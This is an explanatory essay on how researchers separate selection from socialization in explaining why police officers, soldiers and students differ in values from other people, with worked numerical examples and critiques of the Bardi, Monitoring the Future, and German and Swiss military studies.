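# Selection or Socialization: How to Tell Whether a Profession Changes Its Members' Values

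## What a gap between professionals and other people can mean

Police officers, soldiers, doctors and economists often hold values that differ, on average, from those of other people. Social scientists explain such gaps in two broad ways. Training and work may change the people who enter a profession (socialization), or the profession may attract, admit and keep people who already held those values (selection). Both processes can produce the same gap, and much of the research is an attempt to tell them apart. Researchers who study language models now have a similar debate about whether training gives a model a new character or brings out one it could already produce.

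A familiar claim is that policing makes people authoritarian, meaning quick to defer to authority and harsh towards anyone who does not. Suppose that a researcher gives a questionnaire to a thousand serving officers and a thousand civilians, and the officers score as more authoritarian. This shows that the two groups differ at the time of the survey, but not that the job changed the officers. To support that claim, the researcher would also need to know what the same officers were like before they joined and what they would be like now if they had never joined. Authoritarian people may apply to the police more often, interview panels may prefer them, or gentler officers may have resigned years before the survey.

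Researchers have often tried to separate selection from socialization by comparing new officers with experienced ones. In *Values of Police Officers, Recruits, and Civilians in England*, Cochrane and Butler (1980) had 75 male constables rank 18 values. Twenty-five were new recruits, and the rest had more than two years of service. Experienced officers ranked "a world at peace" much lower than civilian men did, while recruits ranked it much higher, and Cochrane and Butler saw strong evidence that policemen's values move away from the public's with experience. But they had each man rank the values only once, so they did not observe any change. The experienced constables had joined in earlier years than the recruits, and the sample left out anyone who had joined with them and since quit. Values may well drift with experience, but this design cannot separate drift from differences between intakes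 or the effect of who quit.

The difficulty goes well beyond the police. Kohn and Schooler's research, from the late 1960s onward, found that people in jobs with a lot of autonomy valued independence while people in closely supervised jobs valued conformity, and other writers often cite it as proof that work shapes values. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (2014), object that these studies did not measure the same people more than once. The workers may have picked jobs that suited the values they already had. There is also some evidence that one-time comparisons are a poor guide to change. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a systematic review of studies that followed 25 adult samples, found that people's values shifted a little over time, but rarely as one-time surveys or theory would predict.

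### Values, attitudes and traits

The word "authoritarian" can describe a person's values, attitudes or traits, which psychologists treat as distinct. A value is a broad goal that a person considers important in life, such as conformity or power, and ranks against other goals. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as the death penalty. A trait is a lasting pattern of behaviour and feeling, such as agreeableness. Someone can favour the death penalty without caring much about obedience in general, so a study that finds a change in that attitude has not shown a change in values.

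Attitudes also seem easier to change than values. Bardi and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Guimond, which found that engineering students grew more punitive towards criminals during their degrees while social science and art students did not, although the two groups had started out much the same. Bardi and colleagues expect values to change less easily because they are more abstract than most attitudes and more central to how people see themselves. They also point out that a police officer who values independence can pursue it in the evenings and through hobbies, and may find a post in the force that allows for it, such as designing training programmes. So a job that fits someone's values poorly need not change them, unless much of the rest of their life changes too.

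Most current research on values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes ten values by the motive behind each. Three matter most for the police. Conformity is restraint of actions and impulses that might upset other people or break social rules. Power is status, and control over people and resources. Self-direction is independent thought and action. The other seven are security, tradition, benevolence, universalism, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict. Conformity, tradition and security lie opposite self-direction and stimulation, while power and achievement lie opposite benevolence and universalism, the two values that concern other people's welfare. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere feel these conflicts. Benevolence usually comes first in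 any group, so we learn something about police officers only if their values differ from another group's, not from the fact that they rank benevolence first.

### How people come to fit a profession

Selection is any process that changes who is in a profession without changing anyone's values. In self-selection, people choose a profession because it suits what they already value. In gatekeeping, recruiters, examiners and people who decide promotions pick those who fit. In dropout, people who fit badly leave the profession or its training.

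In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider joined these steps into a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition, using "selection" to mean only the gatekeeping step. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarize the argument: organizations attract people who resemble their members, hire similar applicants and lose the misfits, and so become more uniform in psychological make-up over time. This can happen without anyone changing their mind or recruiters asking about values. Jackson and Chung point out that people often infer a stranger's character from social cues such as age or education, and a panel that favours a certain kind of background may accidentally raise the average level of conformity in an intake.

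Schneider was writing about organizations, but the attraction step in his account may work better for whole professions. In an early test, *Do People Make the Place*, subjects chose between job offers from two organizations. Those who preferred one differed from those who preferred the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need tested. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' staff and senior managers, and with those of other people looking for similar work at the time. Applicants resembled others in their line of work. Once Billsberry allowed for that, he found no sign that they had picked a company whose values they shared. People seem to choose a kind of work first, as we would expect if they select themselves into professions.

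The evidence on attrition is weaker. Billsberry describes a study of 93 top management teams in American banking. Executives who differed more from their colleagues were more likely to leave, but the differences were in characteristics such as age, education and military experience, not values. Another study, of 344 managers in four British organizations, found support for the attraction and selection steps but none for attrition.

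Socialization, by contrast, is change in a person towards the values that a profession expects, caused by the training or the work. Bardi and colleagues describe migrants who became more concerned with security after their move. They do not count this as socialization, because the host country did not prize security especially highly and the migrants were more likely responding to a less secure life. Maturation, the change that comes with age whether or not a person enters the profession, is not socialization either. Since most recruits are young adults, some maturation will appear in almost any study of training.

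Some socialization happens before the job begins. A woman who has applied to the police may start reading about police work, spend time with officers and begin to see things as she imagines they do. Taking on a group's values in the expectation of joining it is called anticipatory socialization. It is a problem for researchers because the profession has caused a real change, but by the first day of training that change looks exactly like selection.

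Criminologists argued for decades over whether recruits bring the police personality, if there is one, with them (the predispositional model) or develop it on the job (the socialization model). Skolnick (2005), in *Sketch of the Policeman's "Working Personality"*, a reprint of work from the 1960s, gives the best-known version of the socialization model. He argues that danger and authority, under constant pressure, combine to give officers distinctive ways of thinking and acting, which he calls their working personality. Niederhoffer (1975), in *Authoritarian Police Personality*, examined officers' age, religion, education, social class, reasons for joining and several other characteristics, and concluded that most had no direct relation to authoritarianism. This is evidence against the idea that the police are authoritarian because of their backgrounds, but the force may still attract the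 more authoritarian people from every background.

Hadar (1976), in *The Occupational Socialization of Policemen*, listed a third possibility, an interaction between disposition and experience, but she gave questionnaires to her 670 officers and 100 cadets only once, so she faced the same obstacle as Cochrane and Butler. Balch (1972), in *The Police Personality: Fact or Fiction*, asked whether officers differ from other people at all. If they don't, neither model has anything to explain. At least some do differ, since Bardi and colleagues found that English police trainees in the second week of their course already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than the general population.

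### One gap taken apart

A single difference between professionals and other people can have several causes. Suppose that the general population averages 50 on a conformity scale and newly graduated police officers average 60. Suppose also that a researcher has measured everyone at every stage, which almost never happens.

| Who, and when | Mean score | Difference from row above | Source of the difference |
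|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 50 | | |
| Applicants, on applying | 54 | 4 | Self-selection |
| The applicants whom the force admits, on applying | 56 | 2 | Gatekeeping |
| The same people on day one of training | 57 | 1 | Anticipatory socialization |
| Those who will finish the course, on day one | 58.25 | 1.25 | Dropout |
| The same finishers at graduation | 60 | 1.75 | Change during training |

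The dropout row is the least intuitive. It uses the same day-one scores as the row above, so no recruit has changed, but after graduation the researcher removed the scores of everybody who had left. If one recruit in five left, the leavers must have averaged 52 on day one, and removing them raises the mean from 57 to 58.25.

The last row needs splitting again. Suppose the researcher also followed people of the same age and with similar starting scores who never joined the police, and their average rose by 0.75 over the same months. The finishers would presumably have gained those 0.75 points anyway. That leaves 1 point of the 10-point gap as an effect of the training.

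Adding up by kind, selection accounts for 7.25 points and maturation for 0.75. The profession changed its members by 2 points, one of them before they had set foot in the academy. (This treats the whole point of change between application and day one as anticipatory, which assumes that similar people outside stood still in the meantime.)

The usual shortcuts would give four different estimates of "the effect of police training" on the same people, even if every researcher reported the data correctly. Comparing graduates with civilians in a survey gives 10. Comparing the whole intake on day one with those left at graduation gives 3, because that difference includes the effect of dropout. Following only the finishers gives 1.75, and comparing their gain with that of similar people outside gives 1.

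The parts in the table may be less separate than they look. Training might work only on people who already lean toward the profession's values. Suppose the course adds 2 points to the score of every finisher who starts above 58 and nothing to anyone else's, and half the finishers start above 58. The average effect is 1 point, as before. If the force recruited differently and only a quarter of finishers started above 58, the same curriculum would have an average effect of half a point. In a case like this, the 1 point can't be divided into a share due to the recruits and a share due to the course, because it depends on both.

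The dependence can also run the other way. Billsberry recounts research by the psychologist Theodore Newcomb at a liberal women's college in the United States, where many students from conservative backgrounds took up liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance. The students who fitted worst had the furthest to move. An estimate of what training does therefore holds for the kind of people who went through it, and applying it to a different intake requires a further argument.

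This matters to anyone who hopes to change a police force or medical school by changing what happens inside it. In the invented case, rewriting the academy's curriculum so that it had no effect on conformity would only lower graduates' conformity from 60 to 59. Advertising to different people or giving interview panels different instructions could affect more of the gap. Attributing the whole 10-point gap to training would lead reformers to spend money on the curriculum instead of on recruitment and selection.

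Reformers should also ask whether the gap is a fault. Bardi and colleagues argue that valuing conformity and power helps police officers do their job, for instance when a woman under arrest pleads not to be taken from her young children. They also cite evidence that people whose values fit their surroundings report greater well-being. Cochrane and Butler thought that solidarity within the force and isolation from everyone else might explain the gap they found. They suggested that forces could accept the gap and train officers to recognise how their values differ from those of the people they deal with.

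If misfits tend to leave, as Schneider argues, then a force that hires a different mix of people may see the effect disappear within a few years, because recruits whose values differ from their colleagues' will be the most likely to go. In the table, admitting more people who score 50 would lower the third row but might hardly change the fifth. The force would then have to find out why those recruits were leaving before a new admissions policy could do much.

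## When to take the first measurement

Researchers can improve on the one-time survey by measuring people as they enter a profession, comparing them with the general population, and measuring them again later. If the entrants already differ from the general population, the gap looks like selection, because the job has had no time to change them. If the gap later widens, socialization may be adding to it. The date of the first measurement, the baseline, matters a lot because this design counts any difference that exists by then as selection, however it arose.

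### Police trainees in their second week

Bardi and colleagues used this design with recruits to an English police force. Eighty-one trainees filled in a values questionnaire in the second week of a two-year course, and 63 filled one in nine months later. The published analysis covers only the 39 who did so both times. The trainees were aged 19 to 44, and most had come from other jobs, such as sales or office work.

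By the second week the police trainees had sworn an oath in court and received their uniforms, but otherwise they had only sat in a classroom. Bardi and colleagues could not reach them earlier, and thought two weeks was too short for values to change. Over the next nine months the trainees spent time in prisons and other difficult places, worked under experienced officers and made arrests.

People rated how far each value on the questionnaire guides their life, from -1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Some people rate everything highly, so Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's average from their ratings. A score above zero means that someone cares about a value more than about their values in general. To represent the general population, they used 912 people in Britain of the same ages as the trainees from the European Social Survey, a large survey of representative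 samples. These people had answered it in 2006 and 2007, shortly before the trainees began.

Researchers predicted that people suited to police work would value conformity and power more than the public does, and self-direction less. If training socialized recruits, these differences would grow.

| Value | Trainees minus population, week two | Trainees, week two | Trainees, nine months later | Change | Change that socialization predicts |
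|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | +0.73 | 0.49 | 0.32 | -0.17 | Up |
| Power | +0.56 | -1.77 | -1.77 | 0.00 | Up |
| Self-direction | -0.21 | 0.17 | 0.27 | +0.10 | Down |

(The first column of numbers is in units of how widely each person's own ratings spread, and the others are in points on the questionnaire's scale.)

All three entry differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, although the one for self-direction was much smaller than the others. Trainees also cared less than the public about universalism and tradition and more about achievement. None of the ten values changed significantly afterwards, and conformity and self-direction moved slightly in the direction opposite to the prediction. When Bardi and colleagues compared the trainees with the population again, the overall difference on the three values had shrunk a little. They concluded that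 the evidence favoured self-selection, with no sign of socialization.

They also describe the entry gap as small, which is probably a mistake. They report an effect size of d = 0.07 for the three values together. The letter d usually stands for the distance between two averages in standard deviations, but recalculating from their test statistic shows that 0.07 matches a different measure, partial eta squared. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in scores associated with being a trainee rather than a member of the public. It tends to be low when one group has 39 people and the other has 912, even if the groups are far apart. Based on the same test statistic, the two groups differed by about 1.35 standard deviations on the three values combined, which is a wide gap.

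### How far to trust the result

The size of that gap depends on comparing answers to two different questionnaires. The trainees rated abstract items such as "authority", each with a short definition. The people in the European Social Survey read descriptions of imaginary people and said how much each one was like them. Both questionnaires cover the ten values in Schwartz's theory, and Bardi and colleagues converted the answers to a common scale. The conversion corrects for the different numbers of points on the two scales, but not for the wording. If the trainees' questionnaire makes everybody look more conformist, the trainees will look more conformist than the public even if they aren't. Comparing the trainees' two measurements avoids this problem because they answered the same questions both times.

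The power scale was also unreliable. At the start of training, its three items had a reliability of 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. Trainees who rated social power highly tended, if anything, to rate wealth lower. Bardi and colleagues dropped wealth, which was reasonable because few people join the police to get rich, but the reliability of the remaining two items was still only 0.47. They also had to drop wealth from the population's questionnaire, which left a single item to measure power there.

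Thirty-nine trainees is also a small sample. Bardi and colleagues calculated that they needed 34 to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized change, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The averages, spreads and correlations they report can be used to calculate 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average change in each value. For conformity the interval runs from a fall of 0.38 points to a rise of 0.04, and for self-direction from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.27. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against any sizeable shift towards police values on these two. For power the interval extends 0.39 points in either direction, about a third of a standard deviation, so the data don't settle whether trainees shifted on that value.

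Bardi and colleagues did not follow a comparison group outside the police over the same nine months. They relied on the European Social Survey, which gave them only one measurement of the population. This would be a serious problem if the trainees had become more conformist, because some of that change might have been maturation. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years and found that power and conservation values (conformity, tradition and security) became more important to them. Any such change over nine months would be slight, and it would have made the trainees look socialized. The lack of a comparison group is therefore unlikely to explain why Bardi and colleagues found no socialization, unless something else was making these values less important to the trainees at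 the same time.

The study's nine months between measurements may be too short, since earlier studies that found meaningful changes in values left at least that long. The trainees were also less than halfway through their course and had never policed without supervision. The results therefore apply to the early part of training, and an officer's first ten years on the job could have quite different effects.

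An average can also stay the same while individuals change. Most values showed moderate to high correlations between the two dates, so trainees who ranked high on a value in week two tended to rank high on it later. The correlation for security was only 0.12. Bardi and colleagues suggest that security became more important to some trainees and less important to others, because police officers protect public safety while risking their own.

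Their label for the entry gap, "value-based self-selection", is also too narrow. By the second week the force had already turned down some applicants, so the gap also reflects recruiters' decisions. The comparison with the public used only the 39 people who answered both times, so it leaves out early leavers and anyone else who missed a questionnaire. At most, the gap could show selection in the broad sense, including gatekeeping and dropout.

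### Students and migrants

In a second study, Bardi and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 131 psychology students and 65 business students at an English university at the start of each year of a three-year degree. The new psychology students already valued benevolence and universalism more than the new business students did, and power much less. Because both groups answered the same questions, this comparison is cleaner than the police one. Neither group changed significantly on those three values over the three years, but psychology students changed a little on four others, such as stimulation.

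The third study followed 151 Polish migrants to Britain, who reported their values within three months of arriving and twice more over the next 18 months. In the first survey, they already differed from people in Poland on six of the eight values on which Britons and Poles differ, always in the British direction. In this study, values did change afterwards. Bardi and colleagues found that the overall difference between the migrants and the British public roughly halved, from 0.31 to 0.16.

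They draw a general claim from the three results: values change more when more of a person's life changes. Police trainees mostly kept their homes and friends. Students usually moved city and made new friends, while migrants changed almost everything, including the language they heard around them. Other research gives the claim some support. In an earlier study, people who had been through more life changes also changed more in their values. A study of military training, where recruits lived on the premises, found shifts in personality traits within nine months.

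The claim is plausible, but three studies are weak evidence for it, and they differ in length, sample size and participants as well as in how much life changed. The migrants' results are also harder to interpret than the overall figure, because only two values changed significantly when taken one by one. Self-direction started close to the British level and ended above it, so the migrants became less like the British on that value. Their score for power rose from -1.39 on arrival to -1.08 after 18 months, which brought them closer to people in Britain (-0.93) but also to people in Poland (-0.67).

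The migrants' scores on arrival may have been unusual. People who have just moved country and are looking for work may care less about status, then care more again once they settle. If so, part of the change after the baseline was a return to the values they held before they left. A baseline taken during an upheaval can create apparent change as easily as hide it, and we would need a measurement from before the move to know which happened here.

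### What had already happened by day one

Entrants may have changed before the researcher first meets them. The best-known account of how this happens is Robert Merton and Alice Rossi's 1950 essay "Contributions to the Theory of Reference Group Behavior", which Rossi published under the name Alice Kitt. Hyman (1960) credits the essay with popularizing the idea of a reference group, a group whose standards people use to judge themselves. The idea helped to explain why some people do not adopt the attitudes of the groups around them.

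In passages that appear in French as *La notion de socialisation anticipatrice*, Merton starts from the philosopher George Herbert Mead's view that we see ourselves from the standpoint of the groups we belong to. Merton and Rossi added the idea behind anticipatory socialization, that people can also take the standpoint of a group they only hope to join. Doing so may help them join the group and fit in afterward.

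Merton and Rossi drew on US Army research from the Second World War, which Samuel Stouffer and colleagues published as *The American Soldier* in 1949. The research covered more than half a million soldiers in over 200 studies, according to the Social Science Research Council. One part recorded the attitudes of privates and later checked which of them had been promoted. Wikipedia's article *Anticipatory socialization* reports that privates who modelled their attitudes and behaviour on those of officers were more likely to be promoted.

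Promotion could not have caused attitudes that the men held before it. But this does not show that any private had changed. Family or school may have given some men the attitudes that officers liked before they joined the army, and officers may have acted as gatekeepers, promoting the men who sounded like them.

Suppose 100 privates hold the approved attitudes and 100 do not, and officers promote 30 of the first group and 15 of the second. Two-thirds of the promoted men then hold the approved attitudes, compared with about 45 per cent of those left behind. A researcher who surveyed the men only after the promotions would find this difference even though nobody had changed his mind.

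The same numbers would appear if ambitious privates had deliberately adopted the officers' outlook and then won promotion because of it, which would involve both anticipatory socialization and gatekeeping. To find out whether this happened, the researchers would have needed to know what the men thought before they began to hope for promotion, and whether the hopeful ones then moved further toward the officers' outlook than the rest. Without that earlier measurement, the promotion data fit Merton and Rossi's theory but do not test its main claim that people change in advance.

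Recruits can also get a group's values wrong. Merton and Rossi noticed that inexperienced troops expressed more eagerness for combat than veterans did, and suggested that newcomers were trying to be like the veterans but misjudged what veterans valued. Similarly, a police recruit who imagines that officers are harsher than they really are may adopt that harshness before day one, then lose some of it after meeting real officers. A researcher who took the first measurement on day one would record the profession as softening its recruits.

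Bardi and colleagues suggested that values might shift before a course begins, because people who have made a big decision may strengthen the values that justify it. To check, they questioned 107 prospective psychology and business students 8 to 11 months before their courses started. All were quite or completely sure of their subject. The two groups already differed on benevolence, universalism and power by about as much as first-year students in those subjects did. Within each subject, the prospective students did not differ significantly from the first-years.

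Comparing prospective students with first-years gives useful evidence that little changed in the final months before university. But the two sets of students were different people, and one of the four groups had only 40 members, so the comparison could have missed a modest shift. The prospective students had also already chosen their subject, so the comparison can't detect anything that happened while they were deciding. There was no similar comparison for the police trainees, some of whom may have wanted the job for years.

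Military research has the same problem. *Social and Cultural Dynamics of American Military Organization* (Segal, 2004) describes a study of new cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Their values resembled those of career-minded military personnel, and neither their parents' social position nor growing up in a military family made an important difference. The cadets placed little weight on independence and self-control, which Segal and his co-authors thought future officers would need. Segal suggests that these priorities may suit the strict hierarchy new cadets live in. If he is right, the cadets may have adapted very quickly on arrival, adapted while preparing to apply, or always had these priorities.

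### Asking before anyone enlists

One solution is to survey many young people before any of them has joined the profession, then see who does. Researchers can do this for the US armed forces with Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey programme. It has surveyed about 16,000 high-school seniors every spring since 1975, and follows up a sample of each class for several years after graduation. Seniors report what they expect to do next, and the follow-ups record what they did.

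*Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (Bachman, Freedman-Doan, Segal and O'Malley, 2000) used these surveys to compare young men who joined the military with those who took full-time civilian jobs and those who went to college full-time. It covered the classes of 1976 to 1995, with follow-ups to 1997. The men answered the first questionnaire before they left school, so military training could not have affected those answers.

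In his 2004 summary of the findings, Segal says that most of the differences reflected self-selection. While still in high school, men who later enlisted already wanted more military spending and more military influence than their classmates did. They were also more likely to favour American military supremacy, and this gap widened after graduation, which suggests some socialization on top of selection. Future soldiers were more willing to send troops abroad than men heading for civilian jobs, although not more than men heading for college, and enlisting did not make them more willing. Where the military did seem to change people, it mostly strengthened differences that had already appeared in high school.

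Attitudes like these ought to be easier to change than values, yet selection still accounted for most of the difference. The evidence on spending is less clear than that summary implies, though. Bachman, Freedman-Doan and O'Malley (2000), in *Youth Attitudes and Military Service*, a sourcebook from the same surveys, report "sharp increases in perceived need for military spending" among those who entered the armed forces, one or two years after graduation. Segal writes that the differences in views on spending and influence "did not change much over time". He may mean that they stayed similar from one graduating class to the next, which would remove the conflict. If he means that enlistees' views did not change after they joined, the two accounts disagree. In that case, service may strengthen support for military spending, as it does for supremacy, which would not be surprising since the military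 is their employer.

A high-school baseline, though far earlier than the second week of a police course, may still be too late. Of the seniors who said they would definitely serve, 70 per cent of the men and about 40 per cent of the women joined within six years, so many future soldiers had made up their minds by the last year of school. The sourcebook shows plans becoming firmer between the 10th and 12th grades, as many students moved from "probably won't" to "definitely won't". *Trends in Military Propensity and the Propensity-Enlistment Relationship*, from the same programme, finds that most young people's intentions are firmly formed by the end of high school, especially among men. A boy who decided at 14 to become a marine may have spent four years learning to see the world as he thinks marines do. Monitoring the Future has also surveyed 8th and 10th graders since 1991, but its follow-ups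 begin with seniors, so they can't show how he changed during those years.

### Choosing the date

Measuring too early can also bias the results, by making self-selection look like socialization. Suppose a teacher or a bad experience makes a 16-year-old more concerned with rules, and a year later she decides to join the police because of it. The police had nothing to do with the change, so this is ordinary self-selection. But a researcher who first measured her at 15 would see her values move towards those of the police before she joined, exactly as they would if she had been preparing to fit in.

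Bardi and colleagues ran into this problem with psychology students. Those who in their final year were considering a career in management had come to value power more since their first year, while those considering a money-making career had come to value benevolence less. The career plans may have changed the students' values, or the values may have changed first and led to the plans. Bardi and colleagues could not say which came first because they had asked about plans only in the final year.

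The invented police force from earlier shows how much the date of the first measurement matters. Graduates score 60 on conformity and the general population scores 50. During the course, similar people outside the force rise by 0.75 points. As before, the recruits who finish gained 1 point between applying and day one because they expected to join. In this version, they had also gained 1.5 points in the two years before applying, for reasons unrelated to the police, while similar people outside did not change. The researcher subtracts 0.75 points for maturation from any change after the first measurement.

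| Date of first measurement | Finishers' mean at that date | Points counted as selection | Points counted as the profession's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before applying | 55.75 | 5.75 | 3.5 |
| On applying | 57.25 | 7.25 | 2 |
| Day one of training | 58.25 | 8.25 | 1 |
| Graduation | 60 | 10 | 0 |

Measuring people when they apply gives the correct answer of 2 points only because the example puts all the anticipatory change after that date. If the recruits had begun to change when they first thought of joining, a year before they applied, the right baseline would be a year earlier.

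The baseline should fall just before the earliest influence that the researcher wants to credit to the profession. To study the effect of the police academy's curriculum, the researcher should take it on day one, and any anticipatory change counts as part of what recruits bring with them. To study whether the police as an institution changes people, including through its reputation and the prospect of joining, the researcher should take it when people begin to think seriously about joining. That point differs from person to person, so the researcher has to ask about it. Monitoring the Future's question about plans is a good model, particularly if the same people answer it every year, because researchers could then see whether their attitudes changed before or after their intentions did.

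Researchers who can take only one baseline measurement should say which processes they have counted as selection. Two baselines are much better. If researchers measure people before they apply and again on day one, the change sets a rough upper limit on anticipatory socialization. This holds only if the researchers also know how much similar people outside the profession changed over the same period, and if the recruits had not already begun to change before the first measurement. Questionnaire answers at the application stage are useful only if applicants believe that recruiters will never see them.

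Early baselines are expensive because most of the people surveyed never join the profession. The Monitoring the Future team's related study of who enlists drew on more than 100,000 high school seniors and followed up over 15,000 of them. A police force could not run a study that large alone, but it could survey everyone who asks for an application form. That would reach people later than a school survey does, but before recruiters have turned anybody away.

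## Choosing people to compare the trainees with

A well-timed baseline shows how much trainees change after it, but not why. Maturation and outside events may each account for some of the change. A police scandal or a recession between two questionnaires, for example, may shift the trainees' answers and everybody else's by the same amount. A researcher who follows only the trainees will attribute all of the change to the training.

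Researchers still publish studies of trainees without a comparison group. PsyPost's *Army basic training appears to reshape how the brain processes reward* describes one that linked the stress of basic training to weaker brain responses to rewards. The researchers acknowledged that they had no control group of recruits who took the same tests but didn't go through the training. The responses might have weakened anyway, for instance because the test was no longer new.

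Following only the trainees can also hide an effect. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025), in *Changing Minds*, studied about 300,000 American students who had reported their politics on entering college and again at graduation. On average, students became about seven percentage points more likely to call themselves liberal or far left, but economics and business students hardly changed. Looking only at those students would suggest that college had no effect on their politics, while comparing them with other students suggests that something kept them from moving left.

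### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

The usual remedy is a calculation called difference-in-differences. The researcher measures the trainees and a comparison group outside the profession at the same two times, and then subtracts one change from the other:

effect of training = (trainees after − trainees before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

In the invented police force, that is 1.75 − 0.75, or 1 point. It also equals the gap between the groups afterwards minus the gap before, so the groups don't have to start level. If selection has already put the trainees eight points ahead, those eight points are in both gaps and cancel out. Any other constant difference between the groups cancels too, even if nobody measured it.

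The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the training, the trainees would have changed as much, on average, as the comparison group did. Nobody can observe this, because the trainees did train. Researchers with at least two measurements from before the training can check whether the groups were changing in parallel then. That is useful evidence, but groups that changed in parallel until age 18 may still diverge at 19 for reasons unrelated to the training.

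A badly chosen comparison group easily breaks the assumption. Recruits aged 20 are still maturing, while civilians aged 45 have mostly finished, so comparing the two would make the recruits' growing up look like an effect of the academy.

The result can also depend on the scale used to measure change. If support for harsher sentences rises from 40 to 60 per cent among trainees and from 20 to 30 per cent among civilians, trainees have moved ten percentage points further, but support has grown by half in both groups. Whether we conclude that the training had an effect depends on whether we would otherwise have expected equal percentage-point changes or equal proportional changes, and we can't tell which from these four numbers. The problem gets worse the further apart the groups start, which is a good reason to look for a comparison group that starts close to the trainees.

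### Building a group that resembles the entrants

Such a group rarely exists ready-made, but a researcher with data on a large pool of outsiders can build one. The most common tool is the propensity score, the probability that a person with certain characteristics enters the profession. Researchers estimate it from baseline data such as age, schooling and test scores, usually with a regression. They can then match each entrant with outsiders who had nearly the same score, or keep all the outsiders and give more weight to those who look like entrants. An outsider with propensity score p gets a weight of p/(1 − p).

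Take 1,000 school-leavers, of whom 200 are strict about rules and 800 are relaxed. A hundred of each kind join the police.

| | Join | Stay out | Propensity score | Weight of each outsider | Outsiders after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| Relaxed | 100 | 700 | 0.125 | 1/7 | 100 |

Half the recruits are strict, and after weighting so is half the comparison group. Suppose that over the next year strict people gain 2 points on conformity with or without training, relaxed people gain none, and the training adds 1 point for everyone who takes it. The recruits then gain 2 points on average. Without weights, the comparison group gains only 0.25 points, which would put the effect of training at 1.75. With weights, it gains 1 point, which gives the correct estimate of 1.

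With only two kinds of people, a researcher could compare recruits directly with outsiders of the same kind. The score is useful when there are a dozen characteristics and no outsider matches a recruit on all of them. It reduces the dozen to one number, and recruits and outsiders with the same number have the same mix of characteristics on average. Good studies then check that the two groups are alike. The method also needs some outsiders of every kind. If every strict school-leaver had joined, there would be nobody to compare them with.

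Matching can't balance traits that researchers did not record. *Post-high school military enlistment and long-term well-being* compared 576 young people who enlisted with 576 who did not, matched on their race, sex, general health and parents' education when they were 14.7 years old on average. Two boys could match on all four even if only one of them wanted to join the army.

Some unmeasured motives do no harm. If people who want to join are three points more conformist than others both before and after training, difference-in-differences removes the three points. The motives to worry about are those that would have changed people over the same months anyway. A young man who enlists because he wants to become more disciplined may already be getting up earlier and running every morning, and he might have kept it up as a civilian. Matching him with a civilian who is equally disciplined at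 the baseline does not help, because his discipline is already increasing and the civilian's may not be. The estimated effect of the army then includes improvement that came from his own resolve.

### Military service in Germany and Switzerland

In the early 2000s, German men had to do nine months of military service or a civilian alternative. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) compared men who chose military service with men who chose the civilian alternative. The men had taken personality tests in high school, and they were tested again about two years later, after their service. The tests measured the "Big Five" traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience) rather than values, but the design would work for either.

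Men who later chose the military were already less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience in high school. Fradera (2012) explains in *Be all you can be*, a digest of the study, that the researchers allowed for this selection by matching the men on their personality before service, which left 241 soldiers and 628 civilians with similar starting scores.

Both groups then became more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic. Only agreeableness changed by different amounts. It rose by 0.32 standard deviations among the civilians and 0.21 among the soldiers, a small effect of about −0.11 standard deviations. If the groups started level, the average soldier would end up less agreeable than about 54% of the civilians.

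The soldiers became more agreeable, though by less than the civilians did, but Washington University published the result under the headline *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable* (2012). Jackson is careful on this point in the article, and says that much of the maturity people credit to the military comes from changes most young men go through at that age. Without the civilians for comparison, a researcher would have credited military service with making men more agreeable, more conscientious and calmer.

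The difference in agreeableness was still there five years after training, when many of the men had gone to university or found jobs. But there are a few reasons to doubt that military service caused it.

The civilians in the study were doing community service, which may have made them kinder. According to a Syracuse University summary of the study, soldiers may also have missed experiences that help other young men become more agreeable. The figure of −0.11 compares two kinds of service, so it could be the same if the military had no effect and community service had a positive effect.

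Matching on personality could also have created some of the difference. Test scores are partly chance, and the civilians were more agreeable than the soldiers to begin with. Choosing civilians who scored as low as soldiers would therefore include some who happened to score below their usual level that day. They would score higher on the next test without having changed. But this rebound mostly happens once, so it can't explain why the civilians' scores kept rising for years.

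The later results raise a more serious doubt. Some of the men took two further tests, two years apart, and Fradera describes the civilians' agreeableness as climbing steadily over all six years while the soldiers' barely climbed. So the gap apparently kept widening long after the nine-month service had ended. Service may have changed how the soldiers developed afterwards. But agreeableness may already have been rising more slowly in men who preferred the army to community service, in which case the parallel trends assumption fails. The researchers tested the men only once before service, so they could not compare the two groups' earlier trends. A conscription lottery would have helped, because chance would have decided who served.

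In *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn (2026) tested 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians four times over 54 weeks, a period that included the soldiers' 18-week basic training. They weighted the civilians to make the groups comparable.

At the start of training, the soldiers were more conscientious and less open-minded than the civilians. Between the first two tests, which spanned basic training, the soldiers gained more than the civilians in conscientiousness, extraversion, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and self-esteem. After that the two groups changed alike, which suggests that the soldiers kept their gains. But the number of participants fell from 1,632 to 288 over the study, so it may have missed some later losses.

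The two studies agree on little except that young people who enter the military tend to be less open to new experiences beforehand. In Germany, military service seemed to slow the growth of agreeableness and not affect other traits. In Switzerland, it seemed to speed up the growth of three other traits.

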